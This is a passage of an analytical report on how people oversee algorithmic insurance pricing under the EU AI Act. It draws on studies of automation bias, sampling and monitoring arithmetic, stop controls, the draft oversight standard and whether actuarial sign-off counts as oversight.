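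The officers added more value when their notes recorded things that are hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why someone had sued the borrower. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might be trying to meet weekly targets. They also did worse at peak hours, in the half hour before dinner, and with industries they did not know. Complexity and fatigue accounted for 38% of the explanatory power of the researchers' statistical model, compared with 14% for conflicts of interest and 10% for the officers' extra information.

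In July 2024, the company began to count loan defaults explicitly in the officers' evaluations. The officers then made better use of their extra information. Most conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more damage than before. The study covers only approved loans, so it doesn't show how many good applicants the officers turned away.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams) reports another randomised experiment, in which an algorithm and human underwriters separately assessed car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones.

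This result is awkward for insurers, which usually refer complicated cases to people. But the experiment compared people with an algorithm and did not test how well people check one. A life underwriter can also ask for a medical report before deciding, which may matter more than skill at weighing the data already in the file.

### Hotel rooms and clearance sales

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed millions of price recommendations at nine hotels. Managers changed the price of a given room for a given date about once a month, while the software revised its recommendation four times as often. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. This rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price, so managers used their own judgement least on the largest changes,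 where a mistake could cost the most.

The screen design probably contributed. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the managers often had access to precise information of their own but rarely used it. They also infer that the software exaggerated its recommended changes by about 20% because busy managers were more likely to act on a larger change.

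According to the same estimates, the managers' decisions reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing a price. Full automation would have reduced them by 4–36%, depending on the hotel, but about 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often. Frequent price changes are valuable for hotel rooms, but much less so for a life insurance premium that an insurer may set once for many years.

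Managers at the fashion retailer Zara, by contrast, often rejected the advice of software that recommended markdowns during clearance sales. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in winter 2010, managers followed the advice in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores and in 46.4% where a franchise did. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

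These overrides probably reduced revenue, because a pilot had shown that the software raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. The managers' pay depended on revenue, so they had a reason to follow its recommendations. The researchers attribute the overrides to the managers' long-standing habit of cutting prices to clear stock. When there were more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the software more often, while franchise managers, if anything, overrode it less. Overwork therefore doesn't always lead to more approvals, and can make people fall back on old rules of thumb.

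Zara later showed managers the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, which made no significant difference by itself. After Zara added a reference point to compare it with, franchise managers followed the advice 9.5 percentage points more often. The non-smoker comparison price on Ben's screen might help an underwriter in a similar way, but following recommendations more often is an improvement only when they are good.

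### When discretion helps the seller

Car loans show why an insurer should not judge its reviewers by profit. In the US, a lender typically quotes an interest rate to a car dealer, who then negotiates the rate the customer pays. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, examined 2.1 million approved loan applications from 2009 onwards. Dealers changed the lender's rate on 60% of the loans without subsidised rates, and they raised it more than twice as often as they lowered it.

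The researchers estimate that the dealers' changes increased profits by about 11%, and that optimised central pricing could have added up to 20% more. Dealers earned the extra profit by judging how much each customer was willing to pay. The marked-up €310 renewal premium in the earlier example likewise increases the insurer's recorded profit without correcting an error.

Dealers have an incentive to do this because their arrangements with lenders reward them for raising loan prices (Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues, 2020, *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*). To protect consumers from possible discrimination, several banks took away the dealers' discretion. Jiang, Wei and colleagues, in *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto Loan Market*, found that interest rates at these banks then fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. The banks also lost market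 share among customers with low scores, so fewer of the people who stood to gain borrowed from them.

Removing the salesperson does not remove the mark-up. *What Car Loans Can Teach Us About AI*, from Smith School of Business, describes a Canadian study in which models with rich customer data judged price sensitivity better than salespeople did.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output, as Anna did with the €480 premium, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

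The most direct evidence comes from experiments that deliberately put mistakes in an algorithm's advice. In a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan with training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was correct. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of correct advice rather than the effect of wrong advice. Still, medical knowledge and AI training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors.

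Explaining how an algorithm works may not help reviewers much. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In a more hopeful example from the article, child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for objects, much as airport staff search luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading an insurance file is a different task, so these numbers may not transfer. If 20 of 1,000 premiums were wrong and underwriters missed 30% of those errors, six customers would still pay the wrong price.

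The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination, in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much borrowed money to pay back. In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

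About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with an AI which kind they had, and the screen showed how much weight the AI gave each characteristic.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the generic AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians, while the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Even when either AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion.

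Reviewers can therefore ignore much good advice and still adopt some of the bias in bad advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, warned that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

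The experiment was a simplified version of real hiring and lending, and participants chose between two people instead of approving a price. Underwriters also can't lawfully use sex to set an individual premium. But the interviews suggest that telling underwriters to be fair will achieve little if their managers reward something else.

### Are people and AI better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but not negligible.

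People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. Combinations did worse in tasks that involved making a decision than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference on average.

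The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested systems much weaker than today's. Newer AI may have improved the combined results, but reviewers must now also perform better to add anything. The Chinese lender's 2024 results fit the older pattern, since its officers improved many individual decisions but still lowered profit on average.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known case of mass approval in insurance concerns health claims rather than premiums. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system put the claim forward for refusal, and a company doctor signed the refusal.

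According to the report, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. But patients could still be billed for that treatment if Cigna refused their claims.

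Customers in California brought a class action in July 2023, and a federal judge allowed part of it to continue in March 2025. California also passed a law, in force since January 2025, that requires a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Requiring a doctor's signature alone would not have changed much, since doctors had already signed Cigna's refusals. The more useful part of the law requires the professional to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

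The case is relevant to premiums because it shows that an insurer's reviewers can be qualified and have the authority to overrule an algorithm, yet still review its output in name only. However, PxDx picked out claims for refusal, so the insurer had a financial reason to approve the system's output quickly. An insurer setting premiums has the same reason to approve overcharges, but not undercharges.

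### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, first published in 2021, Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and drew on this kind of evidence to argue that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because officials may accept a faulty system on the assumption that somebody will catch its mistakes. If nobody does, the blame falls on the employee overseeing the system rather than on those who built or chose it.

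An insurer might launch a health pricing model that it knows is unreliable for people with rare diseases, and point to its underwriters as the safeguard. If a customer complained, the insurer could say that the underwriter should have noticed the mistake. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an organisation to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice.

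EDPS (2025), a paper from the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, warns that adding human oversight to a system does not by itself improve outcomes and should not deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Those who defend oversight mostly accept that it often fails, but they blame the way organisations set it up. Gaube and colleagues treat it as one layer of a larger safety system and accept that it cannot address some risks. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe oversight as a matter of design, including how reviewers are chosen and trained, their working conditions and the information on their screens. They also want organisations to consider testing whether reviewers detect and correct bad outputs.

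Some evidence suggests that better design helps. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. Zara's reference point and the Chinese lender's new evaluation policy also changed how people used a model. But these effects were partial, and the lender's policy worsened the effects of fatigue and complexity.

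Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. The demand for evidence is harder to answer, because none of these improvements shows that reviewers can reliably find rare pricing errors. The AI Act partly meets Green's objection, since a provider can't use oversight to excuse poor data or testing, but it does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch.

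### What carries over to premiums

The profit figures from the lending studies do not apply to life insurance. Loan officers can learn from their mistakes because a lender often knows within months whether a customer pays late. A life insurer can rarely tell from a single policy whether the underwriter was wrong. Underwriters therefore have less chance to learn, and may do worse than the lending studies suggest unless someone checks their decisions in another way.

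An insurer can't take a normal override rate from another industry. The rates at which people agreed with an algorithm ranged from 46% at Zara's franchises to 95% for large changes in hotel prices, and they depended on the interface, people's habits and the quality of the advice. The insurer would have to measure how its own underwriters respond to premiums that it knows to be wrong.

The effects of fatigue, targets and inconvenient screens are more likely to apply, because they depend on the reviewer's working conditions and not on the product. If approving a €480 premium takes one click and correcting it takes ten minutes, an insurer should expect reviewers to make too few corrections, especially at busy times.

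The benefit of private information probably also applies to referrals, where an underwriter can read a medical report or call the applicant. It is unlikely to apply to an employee who confirms online quotes using the same data as the model.

Underwriters are likely to help most by checking a customer's record against documents the model never received, and least by estimating the risk again themselves. An underwriter who second-guesses a good model's estimate of the chance of death will probably make the premium less accurate, but even a perfect model will misprice a customer whose record is wrong. This difference will matter more as models become more accurate.

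## How can people oversee prices set in milliseconds?

An underwriter takes several minutes to check a customer's record against a medical report, while a computer can calculate a price in milliseconds. An insurer that sells online can therefore issue far more quotes than its staff could read.

Most published figures come from motor and home insurance. Insurify, a US comparison website, says it has provided 250 million real-time car insurance quotes since 2016, or nearly 70,000 a day. In the UK, the software company Open GI once reported two million quotes a day from 15 comparison sites, according to Insurance Age's *Open GI reaches two million aggregator quotes a day level*, an undated article that is probably quite old. The numbers are high partly because many insurers price the same customer. *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that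 a large number of UK insurers compete for every quote and that few quotes lead to a sale.

Life and health insurers probably issue fewer quotes, but even a moderate number is too many to check by hand. Suppose a life insurer issues 20,000 quotes a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or about 143 reviewers working seven hours a day. If the insurer refers only 2% of the quotes to reviewers, the 400 cases would take 20 hours, which three people can manage.

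Three minutes per review is optimistic. Ben took 15 minutes to compare a medical report with an application. If every review took that long, handling the 400 referrals would take about 14 people, and checking every quote would take more than 700.

Reviewers don't have to be as fast as the model, because a wrong quote usually does its harm when the customer buys the policy or gives up on getting cover, which may be hours or days later. An insurer can review quotes in that time, and it can also act before the model issues any.

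### Before the customer sees a price

Before launch, actuaries can test a new model on thousands of past or invented applications. They might price the same 10,000 people with the old and new models, then investigate every premium that changes by more than a fifth. This is the best time to find an error that overstates death rates in one region, because no customer has paid for it yet. But the actuaries approve one version of the model under current conditions, so their tests can't catch a software update six months later that starts recording non-smokers as smokers.

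An approval also goes out of date faster when prices change often. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the insurer LV= Broker moved to a system that lets it update its pricing in real time. Some researchers study reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its pricing rule by trial and error. *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* warns that an algorithm learning only from live quotes could produce "potentially catastrophic pricing policies" in its early stages. If an insurer let a model learn this way, the people who approved the first version would know little about later versions.

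Price caps and floors apply to every quote and need no reviewer. An insurer could block any price below €100 or above €1,000 for €200,000 of one-year life cover. Like the range check on Anna's screen, these limits would miss the €480 charged to a non-smoker. Lowering the cap to €450 would catch that quote but also block the correct €480 quotes for smokers. Sending a price outside the limits to a person is safer than having the software replace it with the nearest allowed price. If a misplaced decimal point produces a price of €2,800 and the software changes it to €1,000, the customer still gets a wrong price, and it now looks more believable.

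The insurer could also set a relative limit by calculating each premium a second time with a simple GLM and stopping any quote where the two results differ by more than 30%. This would catch many of the odd prices a neural network produces. It would not help the non-smoker, because both models would use the same wrong record and produce the same €480 premium.

Referral rules determine which cases the three reviewers see, and a good rule helps them find many more errors. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 daily quotes are wrong. If the insurer picked its 400 daily referrals at random, they would include a wrong quote less than once every two days on average. A rule that refers cases with conflicting records might catch ten of the 20, so that one referral in 40 is wrong. Reviewers might also pay closer attention, since people tend to miss things that rarely appear.

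The other ten wrong quotes would still go straight to customers. Referral rules catch only the kinds of problems that somebody expected, and they can themselves be unfair. If the rule refers everyone with a past cancer diagnosis, those applicants wait days for a price that others see at once. The insurer may also be tempted to narrow the rule whenever the queue grows.

The cheapest check is to show applicants the facts behind their quote before they buy. Only the customer is certain to see her quote, and a line reading "smoker: yes" would probably have exposed the mistake. But customers aren't overseers under the AI Act, and they can't recognise a faulty regional factor. Some would also leave an error uncorrected if it lowered their price.

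### While the system is running

Continuous monitoring means that someone follows the system's figures while it issues quotes, such as the average premium or the share of applicants it refuses. How well this works depends on which figures are chosen. Suppose a fifth of the insurer's applicants smoke and the system normally records about 4,000 smokers a day. That number varies by roughly 57 from day to day by chance. A software fault that adds 20 false smokers a day would go unnoticed on any single day, and the accumulated excess would take about a month to reach twice the chance variation over the same period.

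Software could also find the fault almost immediately by comparing each answer on the application form with the value that reached the pricing model and reporting any mismatch. Monitoring totals is still useful for problems that can't be checked against a recorded answer, such as a sudden fall in quotes to older applicants. It works badly for small groups, whose figures fluctuate too much, and for changes slow enough to look normal each week.

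People don't have to watch a screen all day if software alerts them when a figure or a quote looks wrong, but many of the alerts may be false. Suppose an alert system catches 18 of the 20 wrong quotes and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. It will produce about 218 alerts a day, of which 200 are false. Three reviewers could handle that number, but with eleven false alarms for every real one, they might start closing alerts without reading them. Making the system less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more wrong quotes through.

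### How many past quotes should a reviewer check?

In retrospective review, people check outputs after the system has issued them. They can find errors that no rule or alert was designed to catch. The reviewer draws quotes at random and compares each with the original documents. A short calculation gives the number of quotes to check.

If a fraction p of all quotes contains an error, the chance that one random quote is free of it is 1 − p. The chance that n quotes are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that second chance must fall to 5%:

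n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The number of quotes a reviewer must check to be likely to find an error is about three divided by the error rate. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 quotes, that is about 3,000 checks, or 150 hours of work at three minutes each. An error in one quote out of 100 needs about 300 checks, and an error in one out of 10,000 needs about 30,000.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they miss 30% of errors, they need almost 4,300 quotes instead of 3,000. If their screens don't show the evidence, as Anna's didn't, no sample is large enough. The same is true of the regional error. Even a clean sample of 3,000 suggests only that fewer than one quote in 1,000 has an error a reviewer could see, which at this insurer could still mean almost 20 a day.

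Reviewers can check far fewer files if they sample some groups more heavily. Suppose one applicant in 500 has a rare disease and the model misprices half of them. That is one error in every 1,000 quotes. To be fairly sure of finding at least one, a reviewer would need to check 3,000 files drawn at random from all applicants, but only five drawn from those with the disease.

The sample should also include quotes that customers turned down. People on comparison sites usually choose a cheap quote, so an insurer's pricing mistakes are more likely to become contracts when the price is too low. Many of the customers it quotes too much will buy elsewhere or give up, so a reviewer who checks only signed contracts would miss most of them, including those left without any cover because of the price.

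### What a day's delay costs

Suppose the smoking fault grows until it affects 200 quotes a day, or one in 100, and a tenth of those customers buy. The insurer then sells 20 contracts a day that are each overpriced by €200 a year. If it finds the fault after one day, it has 20 contracts to correct, with overcharges totalling €4,000 a year. After 30 days, it has 600 contracts to correct, with overcharges totalling €120,000 a year.

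The size of the daily sample largely determines how long the fault lasts. The table applies the sampling formula to an error in one quote out of 100, assuming that each check takes three minutes and reviewers recognise every error.

| Quotes checked per day | Reviewers' time per day | Days needed for a 95% chance of seeing the error | Yearly overcharge by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 30 | €120,000 |
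| 30 | 1.5 hours | 10 | €40,000 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 3 | €12,000 |
| 300 | 15 hours | 1 | €4,000 |

Going from 10 checks a day to 100 adds four and a half hours to the insurer's daily work and cuts the likely damage by 90%. Checking a batch of 300 files once a month would take the same total time as 10 checks a day, but an error that began just after one batch would run for a month before anyone could see it.

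These amounts keep growing after the insurer repairs the model, because the repair changes only new quotes. If the 600 contracts run for 20 years at a fixed premium and nobody corrects them, the customers will overpay by €2.4 million in total.

### Taking back a wrong price

Before a contract exists, the insurer can usually reverse a price easily by withdrawing the €480 quote and sending one for €280. Whether it may also withdraw a price that was too low depends on national contract law and the wording of the quote, such as a promise to hold the price for 30 days. Reaching people who saw €480 and left is harder. The insurer may have their email addresses, but some will have bought a policy elsewhere.

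If an insurer finds an overcharge after the customer has signed, it has to change the policy, refund the overpayment and reduce future instalments. It should also check anything else that relied on the wrong record, such as a later quote for health insurance. If the customer was undercharged, the insurer generally can't raise the agreed premium just because its own software made a mistake. EU law gives most buyers of individual life insurance between 14 and 30 days to cancel, depending on the country. A customer who learns of an overcharge within that period can still leave without penalty, which is another reason to look for errors daily rather than quarterly.

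A wrong refusal can be impossible to reverse. If the system rejects a healthy applicant by mistake and she falls ill before anyone notices, a new offer won't cover treatment she has already had. If she dies, her family gets no life insurance payout. Insurers should therefore check refusals before sending them to applicants, even if they review most prices afterwards.

### Switching the model off

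When an error is serious, the insurer may need to stop the pricing model and switch to a fallback tariff. For life insurance, this could be a table of prices by age, smoking status and amount of cover. A fixed table is easy to check and less likely than another model to count as an AI system.

The fallback tariff has costs too. It ignores most of the customer data the model uses, so the insurer will probably set it slightly high to be safe. Suppose the insurer sells 2,000 policies a day and the fallback adds €10 to the average annual premium. One day on the fallback then adds €20,000 to customers' annual premiums, five times as much as the fault that overcharges 20 of them by €200. The fallback might not remove that fault either, because a table that uses the same incorrect smoking record also returns the smoker's price.

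The insurer should therefore be able to stop part of the system. In this case, it could hold back quotes only for applicants recorded as smokers and ask them to confirm the answer. Stopping the whole system makes more sense when nobody can tell which customers the error affects. The insurer also cannot decide by comparing costs alone, because the AI Act requires it to suspend a system it has reason to think endangers fundamental rights.

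EU rules on algorithmic trading, in which computers place orders on financial markets, are much more specific about stopping an automated system. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, an investment firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also block orders outside set price limits, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. If a trading strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.

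Such strictness makes sense for financial markets, where faulty software cost the US firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. A five-second alert would add little for a life insurance premium that takes effect days later. The rule on restarting is more useful to insurers. They could let software pause online sales when prices look badly wrong, since a short pause rarely hurts anyone, but require a person to resume them.

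Cancelling unexecuted orders is like withdrawing quotes that nobody has accepted, and neither undoes a completed deal. But a trading firm usually loses its own money when its software fails, so it has a strong reason to notice, while an insurer that overcharges may see its profits rise. The insurer's existing reports are likely to show when premiums are too low, but it will have to set up alerts for premiums that are too high.

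### Can software do the monitoring?

Many of these measures already rely on software to monitor the pricing model. The software can compare all 20,000 applications with the model's inputs every day, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. The disagreement is about how much of the remaining work people should keep.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, includes two users' differing personal views on automated monitoring. Remy Wehrung doubts that many organisations will have employees supervise every AI-assisted decision. He expects AI agents to record the context of decisions and check continuously that people can still intervene. Mototsugu Shiraki agrees that automated monitoring will grow but replies that it can only confirm that an oversight step took place, and can't supply a person's reasons for a decision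 if nobody recorded them at the time.

A more basic objection is that people who see only what the monitor flags depend on it completely. When it flags nothing, the prices may be fine or the monitor may have missed something, and automation bias makes people more likely to assume the prices are fine. Adding a second monitor helps only if it misses different quotes. If each independently misses one wrong quote in ten, both will miss one in 100. But if the insurer trained both on the same past data, they may miss nearly the same ones.

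The case for software is still stronger, because without it, nobody would realistically look at most quotes. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the insurer to assign oversight to people, so a program can't be the overseer, but nothing in Article 14 stops the overseers from using one. Biewer and colleagues propose a fairness monitor that overseers would use in this way.

People should keep the decisions that involve judgement, such as what counts as an unacceptable price difference, whether to restart a stopped model and how to compensate customers. They also need a source of information that doesn't depend on the monitor. The simplest is a random sample of quotes that raised no alert. Checking 100 of these a day would take one reviewer five hours.

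### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, at the Commission's request. It deals with several of these problems. Older guidance may point readers to the wrong document. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still listed oversight under part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency.

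The full draft of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) costs about €105, but the German standards body publishes the table of contents, which divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Checking a sample of last week's quotes would presumably count as retrospective review, and a warning about a sudden price rise as alert-triggered intervention. The table of contents doesn't name caps or fallback tariffs, but it lists clauses on overriding and reversing outputs and on moving a system to a safe state.

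Three clause headings bear directly on fast pricing. The headings don't reveal what the clauses require, so their application to insurance is partly a guess:

- "Reaction timeframe" probably concerns how quickly a person must act for the intervention to be of use. For a premium, that could be the time until the customer signs, not the milliseconds of the calculation.
- "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" suggests that the drafters accept that people can't always step in before an output takes effect. This fits the reading that the AI Act doesn't require a person to check every premium.
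- "Overload and conflict" may cover overseers who get more cases than they can handle. If a faulty data feed raised referrals from 2% of quotes to 10%, the three reviewers would have 100 hours of work and 21 hours to do it in. The insurer should decide beforehand whether customers will wait or online sales will pause, because otherwise the reviewers will probably just speed up.

Another heading, under measures that the deployer carries out, covers limits to residual risk, which may restrict how much risk a software vendor can leave for an insurer's staff to manage. The standard is unlikely to specify how many quotes an insurer should sample, since *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, says the standard is not specific to any sector.

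Following the standard will be voluntary. The European Commission explains that once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This mainly benefits providers. An insurer that buys a compliant model must still assign enough competent people to oversee it.

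DIN says the public enquiry on the draft, in which national standards bodies and others could comment, closed in Germany on 7 October 2026. No result appears to have been published by early December. CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they could skip the formal vote on a delayed AI standard if its enquiry went well. They would then leave the comments for the next version, so the first edition could keep weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

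The quality management standard, the only AI Act standard to have finished the process, gives a rough idea of the timing. Its enquiry ended on 22 January 2026 (Adam Leon Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and the formal vote closed on 11 June (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It was published by October, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), and the Official Journal now lists it (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready around July 2027, five months before insurers' duties begin.

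Five months is a short time to redesign a pricing system, so insurers will have to choose their referral rules, samples and stop controls before they know the final text. The standards process may become easier to follow, though, because on 27 November Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

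## Does an actuary's approval count as human oversight?

Insurers already employ people to check actuarial models, and may want to rely on them while the oversight standard is unfinished. In July 2026, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), whose member associations represent over 29,000 actuaries, proposed to the Commission that approval by an insurer's actuarial function should count as "meaningful human oversight" under both Article 14 and Article 6(3) of the AI Act. The proposal appears in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the AAE's response to the draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

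The request about Article 6(3), which exempts some systems from the high-risk category, has little chance of succeeding. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and the AAE accepts that individual pricing models "plausibly" do so. The request about Article 14 is more serious because it concerns how an insurer with a high-risk system can comply.

### What the actuarial function does

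Solvency II requires every insurer to have an actuarial function, a role that one actuary may fill at a small insurer and a team at a large one. Article 48, which EIOPA's *Actuarial function* page reproduces, lists the function's tasks. Most of them concern technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside to pay future claims on policies it has already sold. The function coordinates that calculation, ensures that the models and assumptions behind it are appropriate, assesses the data and compares earlier estimates with what happened. It also gives an opinion on the insurer's reinsurance (the cover insurers buy for themselves) and on its overall underwriting policy.

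The underwriting opinion is the closest the actuarial function comes to overseeing premiums. Article 272 of the more detailed 2015 rules, which also appears on EIOPA's *Actuarial function* pages, requires the function to state in this opinion whether premiums will cover future claims and expenses. The function must also consider influences such as inflation and legal risk, and whether the insurer tends to attract or keep higher-risk customers. It reports to the board in writing at least once a year.

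None of this requires anyone to look at an individual premium. In its *Guidance for (Re)Insurance Undertakings on the Head of Actuarial Function Role* (2016), the Central Bank of Ireland expects the head of the function to consider all material pricing policies and processes, but to judge underwriting models only "at a high level", for example by line of business. It does not expect the head to review underwriting controls that risk management or internal audit would normally cover. Other supervisors may expect more.

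Articles 48 and 272 also don't require the actuarial function to approve a pricing model before launch. An insurer can ask for this approval, but its own policy then determines what the actuary checks. The actuary could sign off after three months of testing or after a one-hour meeting, and a general rule that sign-off is oversight would count both.

### The case for accepting it

The AAE's best argument is that actuaries have the expertise to validate, challenge and adjust model outputs, and do so before anyone uses them. An actuary could therefore find the overstated regional death rates in the earlier example, which underwriters reading single files would miss. People often do badly when they second-guess a good model case by case, so an actuary who tests the model itself may also prevent more harm than an underwriter who confirms its quotes.

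Actuaries also have professional duties. AAE (2025), a note by the association's working group on AI, cites their standards on education, continuing training and conduct, which professional bodies enforce through disciplinary procedures. An actuary who approves a model without examining it therefore risks discipline by a professional body as well as by an employer. However, Article 48 requires only suitable knowledge and experience, not membership of a professional body. AAE's *European Standard of Actuarial Practice 2* (2021), the model standard for the function's annual report, binds an actuary only if the national standard-setter adopts it or the actuary claims to have followed it.

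Independence is another advantage, at least in principle. The Central Bank of Ireland expects insurers to give the head of the actuarial function the information, authority and reporting lines needed to advise the board. That person is probably under less pressure to approve a price than an underwriter with a sales target. But an insurer may ask the same actuaries to build the pricing model and then give an opinion on it. Under EIOPA's governance guidelines, which Better Regulation reproduces, insurers should address potential conflicts of interest when they give the function extra tasks.

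The AAE also asks the Commission to build on existing controls instead of duplicating them. The AI Act already lets insurers meet the monitoring duty and most of the quality management duty through financial services rules. Lehtmets expects firms to meet many of the Act's governance and oversight requirements by adjusting processes they already have. But when the legislators named the duties that financial governance can satisfy, they included neither Article 14 nor the duty to assign competent overseers. This omission counts against the AAE, because the legislators could have included those duties if they had wanted an actuary's approval to be enough.

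### Where the actuarial function falls short

Lawmakers designed the actuarial function mainly to ensure that insurers can pay claims. Its opinion on premiums therefore addresses whether they are high enough, and overcharging customers makes a favourable opinion more likely.

In the region with inflated death estimates, 50,000 customers each pay €300. The insurer expects to spend €220 of that on claims and €60 on expenses, leaving a margin of €20. Actual claims average €200, so the real margin is €40, and the insurer earns €2 million a year there instead of the expected €1 million. An actuary could truthfully conclude that the premiums are sufficient. A careful actuary would also ask why deaths keep falling short of the prediction, but might not see the gap if the analysis combines all regions.

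Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which an actuary's opinion on sufficiency barely addresses. The actuary does have to consider legal risk in that opinion, and so might mention that a postcode factor could lead to a discrimination claim. But the actuary would then be treating discrimination as a possible cost to the insurer, and a factor that disadvantages an ethnic minority without provoking a lawsuit would cost the insurer nothing.

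The timing is also wrong, because Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, and the actuarial function has to report only once a year. The software fault in the previous section leads the insurer to sell 20 policies a day that are each overpriced by €200 a year. If the fault began just after an annual review and nobody else was checking, it could affect 7,300 policies before the next review. Those customers would together be overpaying by €1.46 million a year.

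The actuarial function may also lack the power to act on what it finds. Its report identifies deficiencies and recommends remedies. Under the AAE's model standard, the next report should record whether the insurer accepted those recommendations, which implies that the insurer may not accept them. Overseers under Article 14, however, must be able to override a result and stop the system. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and an actuary's approval does not add an override that the software lacks.

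The AAE's proposals support a narrower reading of its claim. The AAE contrasts systems whose outputs a person reviews and can override with systems that determine the outcome on their own. It also suggests that the Commission should explicitly list fully automated life and health underwriting as high-risk, with a person involved as a safeguard. It is hard to count an instant online quote as an output that a person reviews just because an actuary approved the model some months earlier.

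### What an insurer would have to add

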